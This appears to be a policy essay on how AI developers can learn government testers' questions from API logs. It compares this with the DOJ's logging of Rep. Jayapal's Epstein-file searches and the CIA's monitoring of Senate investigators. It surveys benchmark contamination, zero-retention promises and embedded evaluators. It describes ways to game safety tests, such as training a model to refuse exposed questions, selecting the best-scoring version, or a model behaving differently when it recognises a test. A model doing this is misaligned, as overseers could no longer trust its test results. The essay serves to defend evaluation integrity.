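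The log also does not contain the score at which the tester would become concerned. The institute has said that it eventually wants to define such thresholds in advance, using sets of tests. A developer could narrow down a threshold by comparing how much further work the tester did after several models took the same test. If a model that scored 40% led to no further work and one that scored 60% led to weeks of it, the threshold might lie between those scores. The inference would be weak, because the tester might have been reacting to a single alarming answer or might have had more time for the second model.

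Unused questions stay secret as long as the tester keeps them off the developer's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot test of a Google model that used prompts no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. A developer that had seen AILuminate's other prompts could guess what kind of questions the reserve set contained, but not the particular questions.

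The developer's log also doesn't cover work done elsewhere. The institute compares a model's results with those of other models and of people, some of whom may use only an internet search. If the developer works out that its model scored 60%, that could be alarming if people with a search engine scored 10%, but much less so if they scored 55%. Tests run on other systems also leave no record on the developer's server. NIST (2026) has started such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment.

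### Four uses of the information

A developer could use what it learned to fix a general weakness, fix only the cases the tester tried, train a model on the test questions, or prepare its arguments for officials.

Testers want the developer to fix the general weakness, but repeating the same questions may not show whether it has. Suppose that in the invented example the model gave dangerous answers to 120 of the 200 questions, or 60%, and after a repair it refuses all 200. If the repair is general, the model will also refuse new questions of the same kind. If the model has only learned to refuse these 200, it may still give dangerous answers to about 60% of new ones.

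NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all the questions that could have been included. Its researchers used statistical models to estimate the broader accuracy of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. These estimates depend on the questions being representative of the larger set. They stop being representative once a developer has worked on them, and more careful statistics on the same answers would not fix that.

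If the repair covered only the original cases, even 20 new questions would almost certainly expose it. A partial repair is harder to detect. If the model refused 90% of new questions, it would still refuse all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the tester might wrongly conclude that the repair was complete.

The developer may not know whether it has fixed a general weakness or only the logged examples of it. Engineers can train a model on those examples hoping it will learn a general rule, and later find that it learned something much narrower. Anthropic said its redesigned safeguards addressed a whole class of weakness, but a tester could not have confirmed this by repeating only the original attack.

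A developer that knows how the tester measures success can also improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a classifier assessed only on its true positive rate, the share of relevant cases it catches. A developer could raise a safety classifier's rate by making it block many more requests, including harmless ones. They compare this to Volkswagen's use of software that recognised the official emissions test.

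A developer can train a model on a tester's questions by accident if somebody adds old logs to the training data. Trask and colleagues warn that even contracts and zero-logging systems could fail to prevent this. Such training can inflate a model's score, which on a test of dangerous capabilities could make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted a reassuring result would want a low score, and the AI Security Institute has noted concerns that somebody might manipulate models to fail specific tests.

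A company can use the logs to prepare its case to officials without changing the model. If it has graded the model's replies, it can predict much of the tester's report, ask its own experts to look for flaws in it, and brief ministers before the tester does. Metadata could also help, since a sudden increase in the tester's manual work might be a sign of bad news. This use most resembles the CIA's position in 2014, when the agency learned which of its documents Senate investigators held before they had published their report.

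Some preparation is fair, because a tester can make mistakes and the company should be able to respond to them. But it could do this just as well if the tester showed it the draft findings and gave it time to reply. If the company prepares from the logs instead, the tester may never find out. Asking the model new questions would not reveal the preparation, because it doesn't change how the model answers.

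## Institutions that saw their overseers' questions

On 11 February 2026 Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, appeared before the House Judiciary Committee with a list of documents that one of its members had read on the Justice Department's computers the day before. The department therefore knew what the member had been reading before she questioned Bondi. AI testers fear that a developer could learn what they are examining from its logs in much the same way.

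### What members of Congress knew about the log

The dispute grew out of the Epstein Files Transparency Act of November 2025, which required the department to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. By the end of January the department had published more than 3 million pages, after blacking out victims' names and some other material. Some members of Congress suspected that the redactions also protected Epstein's associates. To check, they needed to see the unredacted pages, which the department let them read at one of its annexes from 9 February.

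Members could read the unredacted files only in a small room, where they shared four computers. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said in CBS News' *Bondi had list of a Democratic lawmaker's Epstein files "search history"* that each member had a unique log-in and password, could not bring a phone and could take only written notes. With these log-ins, the department could link every search to a named member. It did not let congressional staff help members or enter the building, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Raskin, Garcia Demand DOJ End Its Outrageous Secret Surveillance of Members* (2026).

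The shortage of time made each member's choice of documents more revealing. In a letter to Bondi on 13 February, House Oversight Democrats (2026) estimated that checking the redactions on the published pages would take more than seven years, even with all four computers in constant use during opening hours. A member with one morning will open the files she cares about most, so the department could learn what she was looking for from even a short list of the files she opened.

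The department's invitation of 6 February told members that it would "keep a log of the dates and times of all members' reviews". The letter's three signatories, Jamie Raskin, Robert Garcia and Pramila Jayapal, said the invitation did not mention tracking members' searches. They were parties to the dispute, but they quoted the invitation's wording, and the department's statement to reporters did not contradict them.

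The members had less notice of this than the Senate investigators at the CIA, who had clicked through a warning that the agency might monitor their use of the system. The invitation may have been more misleading than silence, because someone told about a log of dates and times has some reason to assume that the department records nothing else.

### The page in Bondi's binder

Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, read the files on the morning of 10 February, about 23 hours before the hearing. At the hearing, news photographers photographed a page in Bondi's binder headed "Jayapal Pramila Search History". The page listed at least eight files by number and briefly described their contents, according to CBS News. Jayapal confirmed that the list was accurate, NOTUS reported.

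Fox News' *Democrats fume at Bondi after photo allegedly shows DOJ tracking Epstein database* (2026) described the entries as phrases Jayapal had looked up, while CBS News described them as files. CBS News is probably right, because one entry read "Epstein victim list — all redacted", which sounds more like a document description than a search term. The department may also hold her search terms, since it said it logged all searches. If staff wrote the descriptions, somebody had gone through the log with some care, but the database could have supplied them automatically.

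The photograph and Jayapal's confirmation show that the department recorded what she read, someone extracted the record within a day, and it reached the official she was about to question. In the terms used earlier, the department had collected, kept and read the log. The photograph does not show who asked for the list, whether Bondi studied it, or whether the department made similar lists for other members.

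Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, told reporters he had reason to believe that the department had monitored everyone who visited. The department's own statement supports the claim that it collected logs on all visitors, but does not show that anyone read the other members' logs.

The question came up again on 29 May, when members and staff of another House committee, the Oversight Committee, interviewed Bondi. While discussing searches for President Trump's name in the files, she said that "many of you" had searched for names too. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, asked whether that meant she knew what members had looked up. According to the transcript, *Interview of Pamela J. Bondi* (2026), she replied that she had no knowledge of members searching for Trump's name, and that anyone could search the public database.

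### Whether the list was for anticipating questions

The department said the logging was meant to protect against the release of victims' information. This is a serious reason, because the unredacted files contain names and images that the department had a duty to keep private, and a log could show who had opened a leaked file. Bondi said in May that staff had also watched members in the room and had caught someone trying to leave with a list of victims' names, though she did not say who.

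Protecting victims' names may explain why the department had a log, but not why a page from it was in the attorney general's binder at a hearing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Speaker Johnson says he disapproves of Justice Department logging lawmaker searches* pointed out that the department's statement didn't explain this. The page showed the attorney general which files her questioner had read, which does nothing to protect victims' names.

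Jayapal thought the purpose was obvious. "She wanted to know what emails we were going to ask her about," Jayapal told reporters, adding that Bondi had wanted to use the information against members. Jayapal was inferring Bondi's motive, but the circumstances fit. According to Courthouse News' *GOP leaders split on Bondi's use of lawmaker Epstein files search history*, the rest of the binder contained material about the Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee, including crime figures from their districts, and Bondi had brought a similar binder to a Senate hearing in October.

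Bondi's account in May partly matched Jayapal's. She denied that the department had spied on anyone and said the system recorded everybody who used it. She said a "lower-level staffer" had given her the printout and nobody had told her to spy on members. But she also said she had meant to raise the matter with Jayapal during the questioning and "couldn't get a word in edgewise". She had wanted to explain a graphic in the files that showed men's faces on one half and had the other half blacked out. Critics thought the department was hiding men, but the unredacted version showed that the hidden people were women and victims.

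So both women described the page as something for Bondi to use in their exchange. They disagreed about whether she meant to clear up a misunderstanding or gain an advantage, and she could have meant both. If Jayapal had opened the unredacted graphic, for instance, the list would have let Bondi tell the hearing that Jayapal already knew the answer. Bondi's account doesn't make clear who decided to extract the list or why.

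### What the department gained

The list did predict some of Jayapal's questions. She pressed Bondi on two documents on it, according to CBS News. One was an email exchange between Epstein and an Emirati sultan whose address the department had blacked out. The other was an email with the subject line "Epstein victim list", which the department had published with few redactions although it named dozens of people. The page listed only eight or so files, so an aide could have prepared an answer on each in an evening.

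There is little sign that anyone did. Bondi responded by criticising her predecessor, Merrick Garland, and said she would not "get in the gutter" for Jayapal's theatrics, which required no knowledge of the files. In May, more than three months after the victim-list email was on her list, the Democrats' counsel showed her what seems to have been the same email and asked how it could have gone out unredacted. She did not know, but suggested human error. She recalled that one reviewer had failed to save some redactions, but could not say whether this was the document affected.

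Bondi could tell from the log which documents might come up, but not what Jayapal would ask her to do about them. In what may have been the hardest moment of the exchange for Bondi, Jayapal asked her to apologise to Epstein's victims, some of whom were sitting in the room. Jayapal, who is hardly a neutral judge, later said that Bondi was "flustered" because she had not expected the request.

Correcting the listed documents before the hearing would have been more useful to the department. It could then have told Jayapal that it had already fixed her examples, even though similar mistakes remained in files she had not opened. CBS News reported that the victim-list email was no longer in the public database, but did not say when the department had removed it. The department was also correcting mistakes reported by victims and others, so the removal is not evidence that it acted on the log.

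### What followed

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House and an ally of the president, made the objection that carried the most political weight. He said that members should be able to read the files "at their own speed and with their own discretion", and that he did not think anybody should be tracking them. He also said he was sure it had been "an oversight". That is generous, since the department by its own account logged the activity deliberately, and somebody printed the page. But the description might fit a junior employee who passed on the list without thinking about whose it was.

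Other senior Republicans were less critical. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, called the complaint "pretty rich" given that Jack Smith, a former special counsel, had obtained Republican senators' call records. The comparison may show that Democrats were inconsistent, but it doesn't justify the department's conduct. Darrell Issa told Courthouse News that he saw no problem with Bondi using the material to answer questions.

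Issa had a point, because nobody can remember 3 million pages, and Congress learns more from a witness who has looked at the relevant document. But Jayapal could have sent Bondi the file numbers in advance if she had wanted a researched answer. The department made that choice without her knowledge when it took the numbers from the log.

The three Democrats argued in their letter that the tracking violated the separation of powers and the Speech or Debate Clause, and cited *Rayburn*, the case about the FBI's search of a congressman's office. They demanded that the tracking stop, and asked for terminals in the Capitol that the department would not monitor. They also asked Bondi to answer five questions by 20 February: whose searches the department had tracked, why it collected the information and how it had used it for the hearing, how long it kept the records, how many staff had worked on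 them, and what else it was collecting about members.

The department responded by repeating its earlier statement about protecting victims, according to Axios' *Dems tell DOJ to "immediately cease" Epstein files "spying"*. Raskin also asked the department's inspector general to investigate, but that office declined to comment, according to The Independent's *Key Democrat accuses the Justice Department of 'spying' on lawmakers*.

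Bondi said she met Jayapal in her office for about an hour and a half after the hearing. President Trump fired Bondi in early April, according to KATC's *Bondi says Blanche led Epstein review, cites privilege on Trump discussions*. At the end of May, Frost was still trying to find out why she had brought the printout to the hearing. Her answers partly explained why, but they did not identify the staffer or say who else had seen the record. She described the recording as "built into the program", so the department probably had not switched it off while she was in office.

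### Whether the CIA used what it learned

The CIA held far more information about its overseers than the Justice Department did, and had years to use it. The agency delivered its response to the torture report in June 2013, so what it found in January 2014 could not have shaped that response.

It is harder to tell whether earlier monitoring influenced the CIA's 2013 response. If the CIA had known that the committee had the Panetta Review, it could have prepared an explanation for why its official position differed from its internal summaries. But nobody seems to have examined the relevant records until January 2014.

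CIA staff learned in April 2013 that the committee's staff had seen part of the review, from the request for detainee videos rather than from a log. There is no public evidence that this information reached the people drafting the response or changed what they wrote. The agency had the committee's draft, so it hardly needed logs to find out what the committee would allege.

The best evidence that the CIA's knowledge could have influenced what the committee received comes from 2010, when the White House was deciding which documents to withhold as privileged. CIA staff checked electronically whether the committee already had particular documents. The results might have affected the White House's decisions, since there is less point in withholding a document that investigators have read. But the emails that describe the checks do not show whether any decision depended on them.

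The record shows that the CIA used its information against the investigators, from the departure of a team member after the 2009 monitoring to the crimes report of 2014. This affected who investigated and how much trouble they were in, but the agency's defence of its interrogation programme apparently did not change.

The two cases support different worries. The Justice Department gave a witness a list of what a member had read, and she says she intended to use it but apparently gained little. The CIA harmed its overseers more, but mostly by accusing them, not by anticipating their questions. Neither case proves that an institution gave a better answer because it had read its overseer's log.

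Such proof would be hard to find even if the practice were common, because the known cases are the ones that somebody exposed. Brennan told Feinstein about the search himself, and Bondi's list became public because she held a page with a legible heading in front of photographers. If an aide had read the same log and told her to expect a question about the victim list, there would have been nothing to photograph, and she would have seemed well prepared to Jayapal.

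## What exposed questions do to AI test results

A witness who has studied an overseer's log may just seem well prepared. An AI model that has trained on a tester's questions is easier to catch, because it should do better on those questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. A question is "exposed" if the developer has had the chance to see it, and "held-out" if the tester has kept it from the developer. The measurements of how exposure affects scores come from public benchmarks, not government tests.

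### Training on a public ranking's prompts

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt the site sends to that model, just as it would receive a government tester's questions.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's prompts and Google 19.2%. A developer could collect more by entering several versions of a model at once. When the researchers tried this, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Old prompts were useful because visitors often asked the same things. Of the prompts the researchers received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

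To find out how much the prompts could help, they fine-tuned a small model three times with the same settings, taking none, 30% or 70% of the training data from the Arena. They then gave each version ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a similar-sized model from Meta. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%.

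Singh and colleagues describe ArenaHard as held out from the training, so the model seems to have gained by practising on similar prompts, not by memorising these ones, though visitors repeat prompts so often that there may have been some overlap. The gain was also narrow. It did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

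LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment was not representative of Chatbot Arena. The objection is fair, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts and an AI model judges the answers instead of people. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results closely match the Arena's rankings, with a correlation of 98.6%, but that match might not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that such training raises the ArenaHard score, and weaker evidence of how far a developer could climb the public ranking. LMArena did not dispute that developers receive the prompts.

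The researchers also did not show that any developer had trained on the questions. They thought it "likely" that developers were using the data in some way to gain an advantage, given how much a high rank is worth. They acknowledged in the paper that most of them worked for Cohere, a developer with models in the ranking.

They also pointed out that a developer can benefit from the prompts without training on them. It might see which subjects come up most and choose its other training data to match, or write new examples that resemble the real prompts. A promise not to train on a tester's questions would not clearly rule out either practice.

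A developer can also test many versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately entered 27 versions on the Arena before it released Llama 4, and they simulated how much a developer could gain by picking the winner. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points on the Arena's scale after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. That correction requires a constant supply of new prompts. A developer with a government tester's questions could try them on 20 versions of its next model and submit the one with the most reassuring score, which would stay inflated until the tester wrote new questions.

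### Old questions and fresh ones

The usual way to detect exposure is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Those problems were on the internet, so they could have been in models' training data. The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from an AI model.

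The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers checked this. People asked to find one new problem among four old ones succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models released before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at nearly every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems' text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised some of it. But even these models could solve many new problems, such as Phi-2, which did 6% worse but still solved more than half.

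The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that these models could do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the problems before. The study is now more than two years old, and its problems are far too easy to reveal much about current models, but its explanation probably still holds. Exposure can raise a score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong, so it should matter most on questions near the limit of what the model can do, which are often the ones a government tester cares about.

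The researchers also had to send their new problems to developers' servers to test the closed models. They believed developers do not usually train on such data, but they held back a few problems in case they were wrong.

### Rules that treat a sent question as exposed

Scale AI took a stricter approach in its own rankings. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model could normally enter only if its developer had never had a model tested on those prompts, because the developer may otherwise have seen them in its API logs. Scale AI could make an exception for a major launch, but it would grey out the model's entry and note the risk. Its leaderboard page still included the first-use rule in September 2025.

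The rule requires no evidence that a developer looked at anything. Its drawback is that a developer's second model needs a new set of prompts, which makes its score hard to compare with the first model's. UK AISI makes such comparisons, so it would find the rule hard to adopt.

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, sends only its semi-private questions to developers' servers and gives very few people access to the fully private ones. The second version of the test has 120 of each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage". In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize planned to use the private set only once, for the final results after entries had closed, so that entrants could not adjust their systems to the private scores.

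The foundation now requires every developer it tests to agree to zero data retention, a promise not to store the questions. It acknowledges that "limited leakage over time" is still possible, so it also releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can practise freely on the public ones, so if the semi-private scores start to catch up, those puzzles may have leaked. But the public puzzles are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize therefore allows gaps of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3 when it checks outside entries. On ARC-AGI-3, where it expects semi-private scores to be higher even without a leak, a leak of the semi-private puzzles would widen the gap.

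ARC Prize also declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because this would have exposed its secret questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In June 2026, Anthropic required that prompts to its most capable models, including Fable 5, be kept for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reported that Anthropic had promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. Despite these promises, ARC Prize evidently did not want the questions kept at all.

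Some testing did go ahead. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize later scored Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement in September after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

A tester can sometimes avoid the developer's servers, but only if the model's weights are open. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's machines "for data security", according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Those machines returned so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems instead of the usual 290, which made the score less precise.

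These precautions concern who has seen the questions. Terminal-Bench, a public test of AI agents, instead announced that it would have an AI model examine every successful attempt for signs of cheating, such as finding the solution online. Its rules also forbid entrants from giving their agents information about particular tasks. An examiner could spot such information in an agent's instructions, but would have much more trouble detecting it if the agent had learned it in training.

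### When the held-out questions produce the higher score

Outsiders rarely know which questions a developer has seen, but they do for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI makes and OpenAI paid for. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see most of them with their solutions. OpenAI agreed not to train on this material, but only verbally, according to an Epoch statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch kept a held-out set to check the results independently.

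On Tier 4, the hardest group, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see than on those it could not. The opposite should have happened if OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 held out from it (50%). GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 25% and 55% on the same two sets. The earlier GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five held-out problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

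The result was reversed on the easier tiers, where GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had in full and 42% of the others. OpenAI had the text of all 290 problems on these tiers and lacked only the solutions to 53, so this comparison tests the effect of having the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that neither this difference nor the model's difference on the harder problems was statistically significant.

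The held-out Tier 4 problems are probably easier, since seeing a problem is unlikely to make it harder to solve. That would also explain why three models in a row did better on them. Epoch could check by giving both sets to models from developers that had seen neither. Faulty questions may also have contributed. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. With only 20 problems in the held-out set, two bad ones could move the score by 10 points.

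The held-out problems were also not completely secret. Epoch AI typed them into the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro, and it had already run GPT-5 Pro on OpenAI's servers. Under Scale AI's first-use rule, OpenAI would count as having seen the whole set by then, though without the held-out solutions. The scores show no sign that OpenAI took advantage of this. But if it had trained on the logged problems, both sets would have been exposed, and comparing scores on them would have revealed little.

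### An invented test with 200 questions

Suppose a government tester has 200 questions and has already used 50 of them in an earlier test on the developer's servers. The other 150 are new to the developer and, on average, equally hard. Without special training, the developer's next model would answer 40% of each group correctly, or 80 questions in all.

The developer might train the model on the 50 exposed questions so that it answers 90% of them correctly. If the test measures whether the model helps with dangerous requests, a lower score looks safer, so the developer might train the model to refuse those 50. In this example, neither kind of training changes the model's score on the other 150 questions.

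| The model's training | 50 exposed questions | 150 held-out questions | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 20 answered (40%) | 60 answered (40%) | 80 answered (40%) |
| Trained to answer the exposed questions | 45 answered (90%) | 60 answered (40%) | 105 answered (52.5%) |
| Trained to refuse the exposed questions | 0 answered (0%) | 60 answered (40%) | 60 answered (30%) |

A tester who looked only at the total would conclude that the model had become more capable in the first case and safer in the second. Either way, it would still answer 40% of questions the developer had not seen. Comparing the scores on exposed and held-out questions reveals both problems, because 90% and 0% are far from 40%. The tester could then report only the held-out score.

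The comparison can miss smaller effects. With groups of this size, chance alone would often separate the two scores by several points, and a gap of up to about 16 points would not be strong evidence of an effect. If exposure raised the score on the 50 exposed questions only from 40% to 50%, the total would rise to 42.5%, and the tester probably could not tell why.

It can also miss large effects if the training carries over to the held-out questions. In the Arena experiment, practice on similar prompts was enough to raise the score. A developer that trained a model on hundreds of questions resembling the 50 might raise its score on both groups to 60%, leaving no gap. That is a problem if the model has improved only at questions in that style and not at the subject itself. To find out, the tester would need different kinds of questions on the same subject.

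For a test of dangerous help, a fall in both groups may be good news, since a general repair would produce one.

By the end of this comparison, all 200 questions have been on the developer's servers, so the tester will need new ones to test the next model properly. The tester also has to keep its own careful records of which questions it sent to which developer, and when.

### How far this applies to government tests

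Exposure could matter more or less for government tests than for public benchmarks, because the two differ. The Arena experiment's settings imply that about 116,000 of the training examples in the 70% mixture came from the Arena, while a government test might contain a few hundred questions. A few hundred questions are probably too few to change a model's general habits, but they may be enough for the model to learn those particular questions.

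Developers want high scores on public rankings but would usually prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Arena and GSM1k studies looked for scores that were too high. Neither measured what happens when someone trains a model to refuse the exposed questions, so the last row of the table is hypothetical. Scores can also change without a leak, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

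None of these studies, policies or test results documents a developer using a government tester's logs to prepare for a test. They show that training on a test's prompts, or on similar ones, can change a score, and that several test makers consider this risk serious enough to take precautions. A first-use rule or a refusal to test is evidence of what the test maker fears, but it is little evidence of what developers do.

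UK AISI is well placed to look for such a case because it reuses its questions. It could compare a new model's answers to old questions with the model's answers to fresh ones, and check the difference against that of an open-weight model the institute had run only on its own machines. A large gap would suggest that the new model had learned the old questions. The institute would still have to find out how, since the questions could have come from the developer's logs, a leak elsewhere or, if the institute had borrowed them from a public benchmark, the internet.

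## Promises not to log testers' work, and ways to check them

Comparing a model's answers to old and new questions can reveal that it has learned a test, but only once that has happened. A tester would rather have the developer promise beforehand not to store the questions, and have a way to check that the developer kept its promise. UK AISI asked for non-logging guarantees early on. The EU has since put one into a code of practice, and several developers say they offer something similar.

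### The rule in the EU code

Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models promise not to undermine outside tests by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluators' "express permission".

The code is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with their duties under the EU AI Act, and those that do not sign can comply in another way. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one that already counts as safe, or if they searched early and could not appoint qualified evaluators.

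The rule appears in the passage about these appointed evaluators. It might protect UK AISI or CAISI if a company relied on one of them for its outside test. It probably does not cover the EU AI Office when it evaluates a model under its own legal powers, because no company has appointed it. A private firm that the developer chose could therefore have a clearer right to secrecy than the regulator, which would have to ask for the same protection case by case.

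Under this wording, a company may not keep the text of a test, even in a security log that nobody opens. Taken literally, the rule also bars a safety classifier that reads each prompt as it arrives and stores nothing, unless the evaluator agrees to it. The rule is less clear about metadata. The time of a request is neither an input nor an output, so a company could argue that it may keep a list of request times and lengths, which can reveal a lot about a test.

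Another part of the chapter gives companies a reason to keep records. Its introduction warns that information about a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company learns of it, and calls on companies to keep track of such information in advance. A company that deleted every test transcript would struggle to do this if the incident began in a test. The evaluator can resolve the conflict by giving limited permission, for example by letting the company keep transcripts of hacking tests for 90 days but not those of chemistry tests.

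Finding a breach would be difficult. The passage does not provide for anyone to inspect the company's servers or certify that it has deleted the text. The AI Office could demand documents, but it would first need a reason to suspect a breach. An employee might report it, and the chairs of the drafting group recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office because they considered existing protection for whistleblowers too limited. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to infer the breach from the behaviour of a later model.

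### What developers said in late 2025

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, compared eight companies' practices with the EU code. Most of what it reported about logging came from the companies' own published documents or their answers to its survey.

Anthropic stated on its Transparency Hub, a public website about its models, that external evaluations used API access "with zero-data-retention settings to prevent content storage". OpenAI offered zero data retention before a model's release only on request, and only "if technically feasible". Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai each claimed not to log or retain inputs and outputs. The institute listed nothing on the subject for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

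Anthropic's wording suggests that its promise applies by default, whereas at OpenAI the tester has to ask and the company presumably judges what is feasible. The other three companies make the broadest claim, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The institute reports it in identical words for all three, so they may have ticked an option on the survey form rather than described how their systems work. A company could tick that option in good faith even if its crash reports still contained test prompts.

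Google DeepMind's entry also shows that a company may not need logs to see its testers' work. The company paid its outside testers and received their analyses, raw data and test materials. Its own experts then reviewed the model's outputs and rated how harmful they were. According to the entry, testers shared prompts and replies where they had agreed to. A promise not to log does little to protect a tester that has agreed to hand over everything at the end, so a government tester needs to negotiate both the logging and what it hands over.

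Companies can also revise these statements. Google DeepMind's position seems unchanged, judging by what Isaac, Messing and Lum wrote about zero-logging protocols in 2026. Anthropic's position became less certain between June and September 2026, when its 30-day retention rule led ARC Prize to decline to run verified tests on Fable 5. Its earlier promise to external evaluators evidently did not protect ARC Prize, at least with a model already on sale.

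The institute's comparison includes both of the main government testers, UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI listed both bodies among the testers of GPT-5. As worded, Anthropic's statement would cover UK AISI, and OpenAI's would let either body ask for zero retention. But these are companies' accounts of their general practice, and an agreement with a government could be stricter or looser. NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements does not settle who holds the records. A government tester could remove the doubt by publishing only the clause on logging, which would reveal nothing about its tests.

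### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access", which raises the question of whether the company monitors the team's work. The six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

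Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. Binding agreements restrict the team, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

These reports leave open whether Anthropic monitors what the team reads. It probably could, because the team uses the company's machines. Earlier that week, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited an unnamed person who said that measures under discussion included having lab employees observe embedded teams at work, to stop evaluators from taking trade secrets to a rival. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The article covers talks with both Anthropic and OpenAI and does not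 show that METR accepted an observer.

How much an observer would learn depends on who the observer is. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use escorts and on-site reading rooms to protect documents. An escort from the security department who checked only that no files left the building would learn little about the evaluation. If the observer came from the team whose work METR was assessing, that team would learn which weaknesses METR had noticed. Employees might also speak less freely in front of a colleague. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would be impossible with an observer in the room.

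METR's position inside Anthropic is more like that of the Senate investigators on RDINet than that of a tester who sends questions through an API. Its staff read documents on Anthropic's machines, and if they also write notes there, Anthropic could in principle read those notes. According to Clubic, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that METR has no legal power to be there, so any privacy it has depends on its agreement with the company.

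METR may eventually settle the question itself, since it said in a statement that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". It has already disclosed another kind of restriction in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where its researchers reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Their terms also let them say whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material.

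That assessment was separate from the embedded team's work, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But the same kind of clause would work for monitoring. It could give an evaluator the right to disclose that the company records the evaluator's searches, who may read the record and whether anyone has, none of which would reveal a trade secret.

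### What each arrangement leaves visible

A tester that uses a developer's model remotely can protect itself in more ways than an embedded team, because it can keep at least some of its work off the developer's systems. The table assumes that each arrangement works as intended.

| Arrangement | What the developer can still see | Who can check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | Everything the tester sends | Nobody outside the developer, unless the contract allows an audit | Time to negotiate |
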